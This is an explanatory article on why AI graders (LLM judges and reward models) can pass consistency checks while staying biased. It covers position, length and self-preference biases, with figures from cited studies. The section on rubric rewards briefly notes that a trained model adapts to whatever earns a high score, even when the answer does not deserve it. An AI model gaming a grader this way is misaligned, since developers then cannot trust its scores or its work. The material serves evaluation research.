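# Why consistent biases in AI graders escape consistency checks, and what can expose them

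## What is an AI grader, and what does it mean to check one for consistency?

An AI grader is an automatic system that scores or compares the outputs of other AI systems. People use graders because language models now produce far more essays, code, research reports and advice than people can read, and much of this writing has no answer key that a simple program could check it against. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, divide the uses of graders into measuring model performance, improving models during training, and building datasets. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call grading by language model the dominant way of evaluating language models and point to hundreds of documented deployments in industry.

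Most graders are either LLM judges or reward models. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade answers. The prompt contains the answer to be graded, a criterion such as accuracy or safety, and sometimes a reference answer. The model then writes an assessment, often with an explanation. A general-purpose chat model can do this without further training. A reward model, however, is trained specifically for grading. Its developers collect pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one, then train a network to give that answer a higher score. The trained model takes a question and an answer and returns a single score. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where that score is the reward another model learns to increase.

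### Verdicts and their uses

An AI grader's verdict is a score, a pass or fail, or a choice between two answers. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training AI research agents, an LLM judge scores a report against one criterion, using a whole number from 0 to 4. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, used pass-or-fail verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, marked short science answers against ten-item checklists, giving a YES or NO for each item. When the verdict is a choice, the judge reads two answers to the same question and names the better one or declares a tie.

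Developers use these verdicts for ranking, filtering and training. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes one such ranking, GDPval-AA, in which models carry out 220 knowledge-work tasks and submit files. A panel of judges compares the files two at a time, and the Elo formula from chess converts the results into one rating per model. In an earlier version, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge and returned a win, a loss or a tie for each pair, according to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*.

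Filtering means keeping some outputs and discarding the rest. For example, a model might write six answers to a question, and the system would show the user only the one the grader ranks first. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, mention this use along with rejection sampling, where developers generate many answers and keep those the grader accepts. They point out that this task is hard for a judge because the candidates all come from the same capable model and differ only slightly.

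In training, the verdict becomes the reward. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) sets out a common arrangement. Each question comes with a list of criteria, and each criterion i has a weight wᵢ. The judge returns vᵢ = 1 if the answer meets the criterion and vᵢ = 0 if it does not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … )

If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and last earns 7/10. Training then adjusts the model to raise its expected reward. A grader's mistakes can do more damage in training than in a ranking, because the model adapts to whatever earns a high total, even if the answer doesn't deserve it.

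### Two kinds of error

*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise* (2021), explains measurement error with a shooting range. Four teams of five friends each fire five shots at a target. Team A's shots cluster on the bullseye. Team B's cluster just as tightly but off to one side, perhaps because the rifle has a bent gunsight. Team C's shots scatter widely around the bullseye, and Team D's around a point away from it. The scatter is noise, or random error, and a shared displacement from the bullseye is bias, or systematic error.

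Seen from behind, the targets show the bullet holes but not the bullseye. A viewer can still measure the scatter as exactly as before and see that teams C and D are noisy and that A and B are not, but cannot tell A from B. Kahneman and colleagues draw the encouraging lesson that noise is measurable even where the true answer is unknown or unknowable. For AI graders, it matters more that a tight cluster looks the same from behind wherever it lands.

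The official vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, has the same asymmetry. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains this vocabulary, defines random error as the component of error that varies unpredictably when someone repeats a measurement. Its reference point is the average of infinitely many repeats, so the definition doesn't require a true value. Systematic error is the component that stays constant or varies predictably across repeats. Its reference point must come from outside the repeats, and can be a true value, a measurement standard of negligible uncertainty, or an agreed conventional value. For graders, the reference points are gold labels, which are verdicts that people accept as correct because they come from a trusted source outside the grader, such as an answer key or a panel of experts.

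Some errors vary predictably, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) illustrates this with height. With an unbiased ruler, the average of many measurements approaches a person's true height. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more. Averaging any number of these reports would leave the exaggeration in place, and because its size depends on who is reporting, it also distorts comparisons between people. A grader that favours long answers makes this kind of error. The extra credit differs from answer to answer, but anyone who knew the rule could predict it.

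Educational testing describes this distinction with the terms reliability and validity. The National Research Council's *Tests as Measurements* (1999) defines reliability as the stability of a test's results, so a student who takes a reliable test twice gets two very similar scores. Validity is whether the test measures what it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach quote a shorter version, "can it be repeated?" for reliability and "is it right?" for validity. The two terms closely match the shooting-range example. Chehbouni and colleagues tie random error to reliability and systematic error to validity.

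An instrument can be consistent without measuring anything. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, give the example of a thermometer stuck at one reading, which no disturbance can change. Norman and colleagues note that a judge that always picks the first answer in the prompt would repeat its verdicts perfectly, so they call repeatability a "necessary but insufficient" property of a good judge.

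### Why check a grader without gold labels

If bias only shows up against a reference, developers can look for it by collecting gold labels and counting the grader's mistakes. They do this, but its drawbacks make label-free checks, which use only the grader's verdicts, look attractive.

The first reason to use a statistic that needs no human labels is that labeling is slow. Feng and colleagues timed 20 graduate-level researchers as they compared pairs of answers. A comparison took 7.3 minutes on average when the answers came from six models of unequal ability, and 10.4 minutes when they all came from one strong model. Six answers make 15 pairs, so at the slower pace one person would need about 1,700 hours to label every pair for the 650 questions in their collection. A label-free statistic takes almost no time by comparison. Zhu notes that any team with a checklist-scoring judge can compute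 one such measure from verdicts it already has.

Human raters also disagree with one another. Feng and colleagues cite agreement rates of 66% in AlpacaFarm and 63% in MT-Bench, two projects that collected human preferences between AI answers. They add that long answers strain raters' attention, so raters miss subtle errors, and that raters tend to favour answers that match their own false beliefs. On this view, human labels are also fallible, and checking an AI grader against them could penalise it when it is right and the human is wrong.

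Some work is too advanced for raters to judge at all. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) start with chess engines, which play far better than anyone who might grade their moves. They propose testing relations between outputs when nobody can test the outputs themselves. Suppose a forecasting model gives a football team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup. It is hard to say whether 50% is right, but the model must then give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because the team cannot win the tournament otherwise. More generally, if a relation P between inputs guarantees a relation Q between the correct answers, the model's outputs should also satisfy Q. If they don't, at least one of them is wrong, even if no one can tell which.

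A contradiction is strong evidence because it proves that the grader made a mistake. Fluri and colleagues mostly use rules without exceptions, so that every violation is a real error, and accept that they will miss some errors. Finding no contradictions is therefore much weaker evidence that the grader is right.

### The standard checks

A consistency check applies this idea to a grader. It asks for several verdicts that ought to fit together, and any contradiction among them counts as incoherence. Five checks are in common use:

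- Repeat: submit the identical input several times and record how often the verdict stays the same, which is the grader's test-retest reliability.
- Swap the order: present the same two answers in reverse order and record how often the preferred answer changes.
- Reword the instruction: ask for the same judgement in different words and record how far the verdicts move.
- Test for cycles: compare three or more answers in pairs and look for breaches of transitivity, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.
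- Compare scores with choices: score two answers separately, then request a direct comparison, and look for cases where the lower-scored answer wins.

Repeating a prompt and rewording it test different things. An LLM judge picks its words partly by chance, and developers control how much with a setting called temperature. Repeating the same prompt measures only this randomness, as Zhu observes, and most judges will look consistent at temperature zero. Rewording the prompt shows whether the verdict depends on phrasing, which it could even with no randomness.

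Feng and colleagues combine two of the checks. For each question, they take six answers, form the 15 possible pairs, and submit every pair in both orders, which makes 30 verdicts. They then measure the share of pairs whose two verdicts disagree, and the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed.

The rules are stricter than they first appear because they also cover ties. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts it as a breach of transitivity if a judge ties A with B and B with C but does not tie A with C. It also counts a conflict when two answers receive equal scores but one wins the direct comparison. A coarse scale can produce such conflicts by itself, since two answers of unequal merit may both round to 4 out of 5. A contradiction therefore does not always mean that the underlying judgement was confused.

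Psychometrics has other label-free statistics, including coefficients of "internal consistency" that measure whether the items on a checklist tend to rank answers the same way. Despite their name, these coefficients do not belong with the five checks. Zhu argues that they depend on the spread of the answers and the design of the checklist as well as on the judge, and cannot separate the three effects.

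### Score, quality, bias and noise

A simple equation keeps the different errors apart:

score = quality + bias + noise

We can write a grader's score for an answer x as s(x) = q(x) + b(x) + e, where q(x) is the score the answer deserves under the criterion in use, b(x) is the grader's systematic error on that answer, and e is random error that changes from run to run and averages to zero. If the grading is repeated many times, the mean score approaches q(x) + b(x). The same notation extends to other verdicts if we treat them as readings of an underlying score. An answer passes when s(x) clears a pass mark, and x beats y when s(x) exceeds s(y).

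A grader's bias distorts a comparison between two answers when it affects them differently. Suppose a grader adds half a point for every 100 words, regardless of content. One answer deserves a 7 and another deserves a 6, but the weaker one is 300 words longer. The extra length earns it 1.5 points, so it beats the stronger answer by half a point. If the grader instead added half a point to every answer regardless of length, the order would stay the same, though some answers just below a pass mark would pass.

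Whether b(x) is a bias depends on the criterion. Chen and colleagues note that a change of tone should change a verdict if the criterion is tone, but not if it is whether a claim fits its evidence. Similarly, a longer answer may deserve extra credit for thoroughness, so length bias refers only to credit beyond what the answer's quality warrants.

The judge that always picks the first answer makes a systematic error. Repeating the question will never reveal it, but swapping the order of the answers reveals it immediately. Whether a bias is consistent therefore depends on the checks being used. A consistent bias is a systematic error that applies the same way throughout a given set of checks, so it produces no contradiction among them. Favouring the first answer is a consistent bias if a developer only repeats the prompt, but it stops being one once the developer also swaps the answers.

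If a grader passes all five checks, how much has its developer learned about b(x)? If the grader's verdicts alone cannot reveal b(x), which other evidence could: answers edited so that the correct change in verdict is known beforehand, other graders' verdicts, gold labels, the behaviour of a model trained to get favourable verdicts from the grader, or the grader's internal workings?

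## Which distortions do consistency checks catch?

A contradiction proves that at least one of the conflicting verdicts is wrong, whatever the correct verdict is. For example, suppose a judge compares two answers in both orders and prefers the first one each time. One of its verdicts is wrong if either answer is better, and both are wrong if the answers are equally good.

Consistency checks are older than AI graders. Software testers often cannot tell whether a program's individual outputs are right, so they use metamorphic testing, which means running the program on several related inputs and checking how the outputs relate. Fluri and colleagues describe their consistency checks as an instance of this method, and one of their examples comes from chess. Rotating or mirroring a position without pawns or castling doesn't change the game, so a chess engine should give both boards the same evaluation.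 They generated 200,000 such positions to test Leela Chess Zero, an engine that evaluates positions on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Its evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

The number of contradictions a tester finds depends partly on how hard they look. When Fluri and colleagues searched for positions where the engine was inconsistent, instead of sampling positions at random, they found up to nine times as many failures. A low count on a random sample is therefore weak evidence that a model rarely contradicts itself elsewhere.

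Contradictions also set a minimum for the error rate. If a judge changes its verdict on a share f of pairs when the answers swap places, at least one of the two verdicts on each of those pairs is wrong, so at least f/2 of all its verdicts are wrong. At least one of the three verdicts in a cycle is wrong, so if a share c of triples are cyclic, at least c/3 of the verdicts are wrong.

The true error rate can be much higher than this minimum. For example, a judge might flip a coin for every comparison. Its verdicts on A against B, B against C and C against A can come out in eight equally likely ways, two of which are cycles, so it will produce cycles in 25% of triples. That proves that at least 8.3% of its verdicts are wrong, but if one answer in each pair is better, half of its verdicts are wrong.

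Consistency checks rely on the correct verdicts being consistent with one another. This is certain when two answers swap places, since the order of presentation cannot change which is better. It holds for transitivity checks if a single standard of quality ranks all the answers. It is least certain when an instruction is reworded, because two instructions that look equivalent may differ slightly in meaning.

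### Circular preferences

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares models' answers to a wide range of instructions. They took three models at a time and had the judge compare their answers to the same instruction in pairs. Their main measure is the percentage of non-transitive cases:

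PNT = (instructions on which the three preferences break transitivity) / (all instructions)

Xu and colleagues used two older OpenAI models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, as judges. They submitted each pair twice in each order and averaged the judge's preferences. With GPT-4-Turbo, PNT was 4.0% for three models of clearly different strength and 8.5% for three of similar strength. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was between 20.9% and 22.9% for every group of models, not far below the 25% that coin flips would produce.

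Cycles are more likely when answers are close in quality, because smaller errors can create them. Suppose three answers deserve scores of 8, 6 and 4. A cycle appears only if the judge misjudges the comparison between the best and the worst by more than 4 points, or misjudges both of the other comparisons by more than 2. If the answers deserve 8.2, 8.1 and 8.0, a single error of slightly more than 0.2 is enough. Xu and colleagues suggest that a judge's unstated criteria can also produce cycles among similar answers, without any random error. For example, accuracy might decide one comparison and clarity the next.

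Position bias, which means favouring an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, also raises PNT. Xu and colleagues checked whether each preference stayed the same when the two answers were swapped. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the preference changed for at least one pair in more than 96% of instructions. Averaging the two orders doesn't fix this. If a judge strongly prefers whichever answer comes first, its two preferences average to roughly 50:50, and the winner depends on whatever small difference remains. When three comparisons are decided by such small margins, the results will often form a cycle. For GPT-4-Turbo, cycles became more common as the effect of position grew, but some appeared even on instructions where all three preferences stayed the same after the swap, so position bias isn't the only cause.

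Most of these cycles disappear when the verdicts are combined. Xu and colleagues found no cycles in the overall win rates that GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts gave 20 models, so a tester who looks only at overall win rates could miss contradictions that are visible on individual instructions. The ranking still changed with the choice of opponent. AlpacaEval ranks models by how often they beat one fixed opponent, and when Xu and colleagues tried each of the 20 models as that opponent, only 20% of the models always kept the same rank.

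### Scores that clash with choices

A judge's scores can also conflict with its choices when it compares two answers directly. Wang and colleagues, who developed TrustJudge, call the share of pairs where this happens the conflict ratio, and they include pairs where the higher-scoring answer only ties in the direct comparison. They measured it on 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from the MT-Bench and ArenaHard benchmarks, using a five-point scale for the scores. The conflict ratio was 23.3% for Llama-3.1-70B, 28.0% for GPT-4o and 36.7% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

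Some of these clashes come from rounding. A language model assigns a probability to every score it could give, but the usual method keeps only the most likely whole number. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that on a nine-point scale the most likely scores were tied for 17% of pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with Llama-3.1-8B. When they compared the averages of the full probability distributions on those tied pairs, the averages favoured the better answer with 72% accuracy for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama-3.1-8B. The whole-number scores had therefore often hidden a correct preference. A direct comparison can reveal that preference, which then counts as a clash with the tied scores.

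A judge can also consistently prefer one answer while scoring the two almost equally. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, chose 29 pairs of strong answers and had two small OpenAI models judge each pair 50 times. On a ten-point scale, the average gap between the two answers' scores was 0.19 with one judge and 0.36 with the other. Yet for the typical pair, only 4% to 6% of comparisons went against the majority. A slight advantage is enough to justify a preference, so consistent wins shouldn't be taken as evidence of a large difference in quality.

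Ties also complicate the count of transitivity violations. When the two orders of a pair gave different results, Wang and colleagues' baseline method for TrustJudge recorded a tie. A position effect can therefore produce a tie that conflicts with other verdicts. Wang and colleagues found that most of the violations involved contradictory ties rather than true cycles. Among sets of four answers, 7.2% contained a violation with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge and 32.4% with Llama-3.2-3B. These figures aren't comparable with Xu and colleagues' percentages, because a set of four contains four triples and so has more chances to fail. One fault can also cause failures on more than one check, so a judge that fails two checks doesn't necessarily have two separate problems.

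### Wording and chance

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested how rewording the instruction affected 25 judges, using 880 items. One pair of instructions was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both answered YES or NO. The judges also rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5 and picked the more relevant of two passages and the better of two responses.

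The obvious measure is how often the verdict stays the same when the wording changes. But a judge may also disagree with itself when it reads exactly the same prompt twice, and this measure would blame the wording for that. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore submitted each item four times, twice in each wording, and subtracted one rate of agreement from the other:

effect of rewording = (agreement across wordings) − (agreement across identical repeats)

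A negative effect means that rewording changes more verdicts than repetition does. On coherence, Llama 3 8B gave the same rating to 66.8% of summaries across wordings and to 100% across repeats, so the effect was −0.332. For one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, agreement was 62.8% across wordings and only 63.0% across repeats, so the effect was −0.002. Without the repeats, DeepSeek would have looked more sensitive to wording than Llama.

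This doesn't prove that DeepSeek was insensitive to wording, because randomness can hide such an effect. If pₖ is the probability of verdict k under the first wording and qₖ its probability under the second, the expected effect on one item is

−½ × the sum over k of (pₖ − qₖ)²

If a judge always answers YES under one wording and NO under the other, the sum is 1 + 1, so the effect is −1. If a judge answers YES 70% of the time under one wording and 30% under the other, the sum is 0.16 + 0.16 and the effect is only −0.16, although the change in wording again reversed the judge's usual answer. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues drew no conclusions about a judge on any task where its agreement across repeats was below 90%. This excluded 11 of their 98 results, including the one for DeepSeek.

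On average, rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points for coherence, 5.7 for factuality, 4.5 for preference between responses and 3.4 for relevance. After allowing for the weaknesses that models from the same company often share, only the effects for coherence and factuality clearly exceeded 2 points, the level the researchers had chosen as practically important. Much of the effect on coherence arises because five possible ratings leave more room for small shifts than two. When the researchers merged the ratings into "high" and "low", the loss fell to 7.4 points.

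Nobody independently checked that JudgeSense's paired instructions ask for the same judgement, which is a weakness. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five judge models on 12 datasets with five versions of each prompt, and had three annotators rate how far each pair of versions required the same task. Other annotators used the reworded instructions to grade answers. The study measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. People reached 0.80 across the rewordings. The judge models reached 0.89 when the prompt stayed the same, but their averages across rewordings ranged from about 0.34 to 0.47.

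These results look much worse than those of JudgeSense, partly because the two studies measure different things. JudgeSense reports the change in raw agreement between two wordings, while Subasic and colleagues use kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance, across five wordings at once. Both studies still found effects beyond what repetition alone would produce. In Subasic and colleagues' study, agreement also depended on the type of task, averaging 0.69 when judges checked whether an answer followed from the evidence and 0.28 when they rated open-ended answers from 1 to 10.

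### Position bias

Repeating a comparison and swapping the order of the answers can give opposite impressions of the same judge. In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges, all at temperature zero. For 17 of the judges, they repeated each comparison three to five times and also submitted the answers in both orders. They turned off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so the results may not apply to judges that reason at length before deciding.

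Their measure of position bias is the distance between the first answer's win rate and one half:

position bias = |P(first answer wins) − 0.5|

Each answer is shown first once and second once. If a judge always picks a winner and ignores order, the answer shown first must win exactly half the time, whichever answers are better, so the measure needs no gold labels. Norman and colleagues also report the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places.

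The table shows their MT-Bench results for four of the judges. Test-retest reliability here is a chance-corrected coefficient, where 1 means perfect agreement between repeats.

| Judge | Test-retest reliability | Flip rate | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.189 | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.122 | 0.125 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.181 | 0.020 |

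Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of the 17 judges and the largest position bias of all 21. A developer who only repeated the prompts would have ranked it the most dependable judge in the group. Swapping the order of the answers gave the other answer the favoured position, and the verdict changed on almost one pair in five.

MiniMax M2.7 had nearly the same flip rate, but the explanation must be different. Its verdicts also varied when nothing in the prompt changed, so some of its flips were probably chance, and it had little overall preference for either position. Chance explains very little of Qwen 3 8B's flip rate, since its repeated verdicts almost always matched. A flip rate alone cannot distinguish these two cases, so a developer needs to run both checks. In Yagubyan's results, an average of 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for their pair, but the order of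 the answers also varied randomly from trial to trial, so this figure combines chance with any effect of position.

The reported position bias of 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B needs some caution. If a judge always names a winner, each position gets one win whenever the judge's preference survives the swap, so only pairs that flip can create an imbalance. The position bias can then be at most half the flip rate, or about 0.095 for Qwen 3 8B, which is half the reported figure. Ties may account for part of that figure, because MT-Bench allows them and a tie can lower the first answer's win rate even when the judge doesn't prefer the second.

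The flip rate doesn't have this problem, and results on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, support the same conclusion. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.979 on JudgeBench and a flip rate of 0.367. By the argument at the start of this section, at least 18% of its verdicts in that test must have been wrong, which its near-perfect repeatability did not reveal.

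Harder comparisons generally produce more flips. The average flip rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, and Feng and colleagues also found that even top judges were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of hard cases. But the rate fell for some of the strongest models, from 3.8% to 2.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 3.5% to 2.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Repeating a prompt therefore doesn't reveal position bias, but swapping the answers does. A check exposes an error only if it changes the feature that causes the error while keeping the correct verdict, or the relation between correct verdicts, fixed. Swapping changes the order of the answers and rewording changes the phrasing of the instruction, so neither will produce a contradiction if the judge's error depends on something that stays the same, such as an answer's length. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that a judge could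 get every item wrong and still earn a perfect score of 1.0 on their measure of agreement across wordings, as long as it gave the same wrong verdicts both times.

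## Which biases leave a grader fully consistent?

Four well-studied biases depend on things the standard checks do not change. A grader may favour long answers, favour its own answers or those in a familiar style, side with an opinion the user has expressed, or accept nearly everything.

Reward models pass the five checks almost automatically. A reward model normally gives the same score each time it receives the same question and answer. It scores one answer at a time, so there is no order to swap, and it has no grading instruction to reword. The preferred answer is always the one with the higher score, so its preferences cannot form a cycle or contradict its scores. Passing these checks is therefore no evidence that a reward model is unbiased.

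### Length

Length bias probably begins in the training data. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out that developers tell annotators to prefer informative answers, which are usually longer. A reward model trained on those choices may learn to reward length itself. They trained a reward model from Llama 3.1 8B, and its scores on the RM-Bench benchmark had a correlation of 0.533 with answer length. In its training data, the preferred answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens, or word pieces, against 707, counting the question). They conclude that the model had learned a false rule that longer is better.

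The evidence doesn't quite support that conclusion. The longer answer could still have won most of the training pairs if a few rejected answers were extremely long. The bigger problem is that a correlation between score and length doesn't measure bias. If score = quality + bias + noise, and the noise is unrelated to length, then

cov(score, length) = cov(quality, length) + cov(bias, length)

where cov, the covariance, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose every extra 100 words adds content worth half a point. An unbiased grader's scores will then rise with length. Now suppose that the long answers are padded and deserve half a point less per 100 words, while the grader adds half a point per 100 words. Its scores will show no relationship with length, despite a large bias.

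Norman and colleagues looked for length bias in their 21 LLM judges and found almost none. They calculated the correlation between each judge's verdicts and the difference in length between the two answers (A minus B), using both orders of every MT-Bench pair. All 21 correlations were below 0.011. They concluded that length has become a much smaller concern in practice, but cautioned that they had used only one comparison prompt.

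Judging each pair in both orders could have hidden the bias. Suppose A is 300 words longer than B and the judge always picks the longer answer. The first answer wins in the original order and the second wins after the swap. If the analysis records the verdicts as +1 and −1 by position but keeps the length difference at +300 both times, the two runs cancel out and the correlation is zero. If it records both the verdict and the length difference by position, or both as A relative to B, the correlation shows the bias. Norman and colleagues do not state which method they used.

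The 21 correlations are small enough to suggest that opposing effects may have cancelled out. In a sample the size of MT-Bench (2,391 pairs), two unrelated quantities will typically have a correlation of about 0.02, positive or negative, by chance. The largest of the 21 values is half that. This doesn't prove cancellation, because the judges all read the same pairs and their results probably move together. But the finding is too uncertain to outweigh studies that varied length while controlling quality.

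Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran such a test on five reward models. They had a language model answer a set of school maths problems, writing a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer of similar length (184 words) and a verbose version of the correct answer (477 words) for each. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one. The last column shows the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models.

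| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer verbose | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar. Its accuracy rose to 84% only because it rewarded length. The four newer models made more mistakes when the correct answer was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected for it. Some of the penalty for long answers may reflect clumsy writing, since a small model produced the verbose versions, but a correct solution should still score higher than an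 incorrect one.

All four of these newer models nevertheless gave higher scores to longer answers on RewardBench 2. The two tests use different questions, so the results don't strictly conflict. But a developer who saw only the correlations might conclude that the models favour length and penalise long answers, which would make the models' mistakes on the maths problems worse. Pooling answers to different questions can also inflate a correlation, because some questions call for longer answers and may attract higher scores. On prompts from AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation was 0.316 when all answers were pooled, but only 0.10 among answers to the same prompt.

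Controlled tests of LLM judges also find length effects in both directions. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with longer versions that were no better. On a scale where zero means no preference, three judges favoured the longer versions by 0.24 to 0.44, while a Claude model slightly disfavoured them, at −0.12. When the longer answer was better because the shorter one had been cut off, all four judges preferred it in 88% to 100% of cases.

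*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) suggests that judges respond more to apparent substance than to the number of words. It tested 15 judges on obvious filler and, separately, on authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content. Judges penalised the filler, so a test that pads answers with filler could miss a preference for authoritative-sounding but empty clauses.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better out of eight. They had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising physicians, then rank all eight answers to each question. They compared answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, and adjusted for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared in the list. However, they didn't control for quality, and longer medical answers may well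 be more complete.

An LLM judge that gives a fixed bonus per word passes even the test for cycles, because quality plus the bonus still places all the answers on a single scale. Comparing its scores with its choices between answers could reveal the bias only if length counted more in one format than in the other.

### Self-preference

A grader shows self-preference when it favours answers written by itself, by related models or in their style more than the answers' quality warrants. The influential early study *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found a correlation between how well a model recognised its own news summaries and how strongly it tended to prefer them.

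The difficulty is that a strong model should often prefer its own answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the deserved part from the rest:

self-preference bias = (undeserved votes for itself) − (deserved votes it failed to give itself)

Suppose a judge's answer is better than its rival's in 70% of pairs. If the judge votes for itself in 95% of those pairs and in 40% of the others, it votes for itself in 78.5% of all pairs. Most of these votes are correct. It wrongly votes for itself in 12% of all pairs and wrongly votes for its rival in 3.5%, so its net bias toward itself is 8.5 percentage points.

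A judge that votes for its own inferior answer may not be favouring itself. If it answered the question wrongly, it may also struggle to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. They counted only the extra votes for the judge's own answer as self-preference. On a reading-comprehension test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35.3% chance of winning, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

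Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier experiments, covering 16 models and nine datasets, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. In their introduction, they attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty, but in their abstract they seem to apply the same figure to the results that remained significant. The individual results are more reliable than this figure, and some still show self-preference. On AlpacaEval, three Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion parameters or fewer showed no excess preference for their own inferior answers, but the excess was 4.9 points for the 7B model, 9.2 for the 14B and 11.9 for the 32B.

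The AlpacaEval data came from an experiment using the method of *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which subtracts a "gold" judgment of each answer from the score the judge gives its own work. The gold judgments came from a panel of three other language models, so the method would miss any preference they shared with the judge.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also found that apparent self-preference disappeared after controlling for other differences. Before those controls, the gap between the scores judges gave their own answers and those they gave other models' answers varied widely across the ten judges. Kimi K2.6 scored its own answers 1.09 points higher and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 higher, but Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 lower. These raw gaps can reflect the quality of the answers as much as the judges' biases.

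Another way to control for quality is to keep the answer the same and change the judge. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, did this with four families of older open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. No model judged its own answers, so the study measured preference for related models. For each pair of answers, a win counted as 1 and a tie as ½. The average share of support that a judge gives a candidate can then be written as

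support = ½ + candidate's strength + affinity between judge and candidate

Comparing different judges' support for the same candidate shows how much a judge favors its own family, without mixing in the candidate's strength. In Awuni and colleagues' data, the Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, while the other judges gave them 54.4%. For Yi, the figures were 49.7% and 42.1%. Both judges therefore favored their own family by 7.6 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for Llama's judge and 8.4 for Gemma's. The more obvious measure, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, had a correlation of 0.95 with the candidates' strength. By that measure, Qwen appeared strongly biased, at 16.0 points, and Yi not at all, at −0.4.

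The preference barely changed when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human judgments of which answer was better. On the pairs where two annotators agreed, the estimated effect was 0.370 log-odds without the human judgments and 0.382 with them. The annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs they judged, so the control may have missed some differences in quality.

The family preference also remained after Awuni and colleagues averaged the results from both answer orders. These judges were inconsistent, reversing their verdict on 55.4% of pairs when the order changed. Averaging probably understates the preference, because it turns each reversed pair into a tie, which erases any preference on that pair.

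Ansari and colleagues used a similar comparison for current models. If seven other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is two places. The bias averaged 1.22 places in a ranking of eight. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 places (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 places (GPT-5.6 Sol). Correcting for the order of presentation did not change the average, and removing the grading criteria from the prompt gave an average of 1.26 on a sample of 100 questions.

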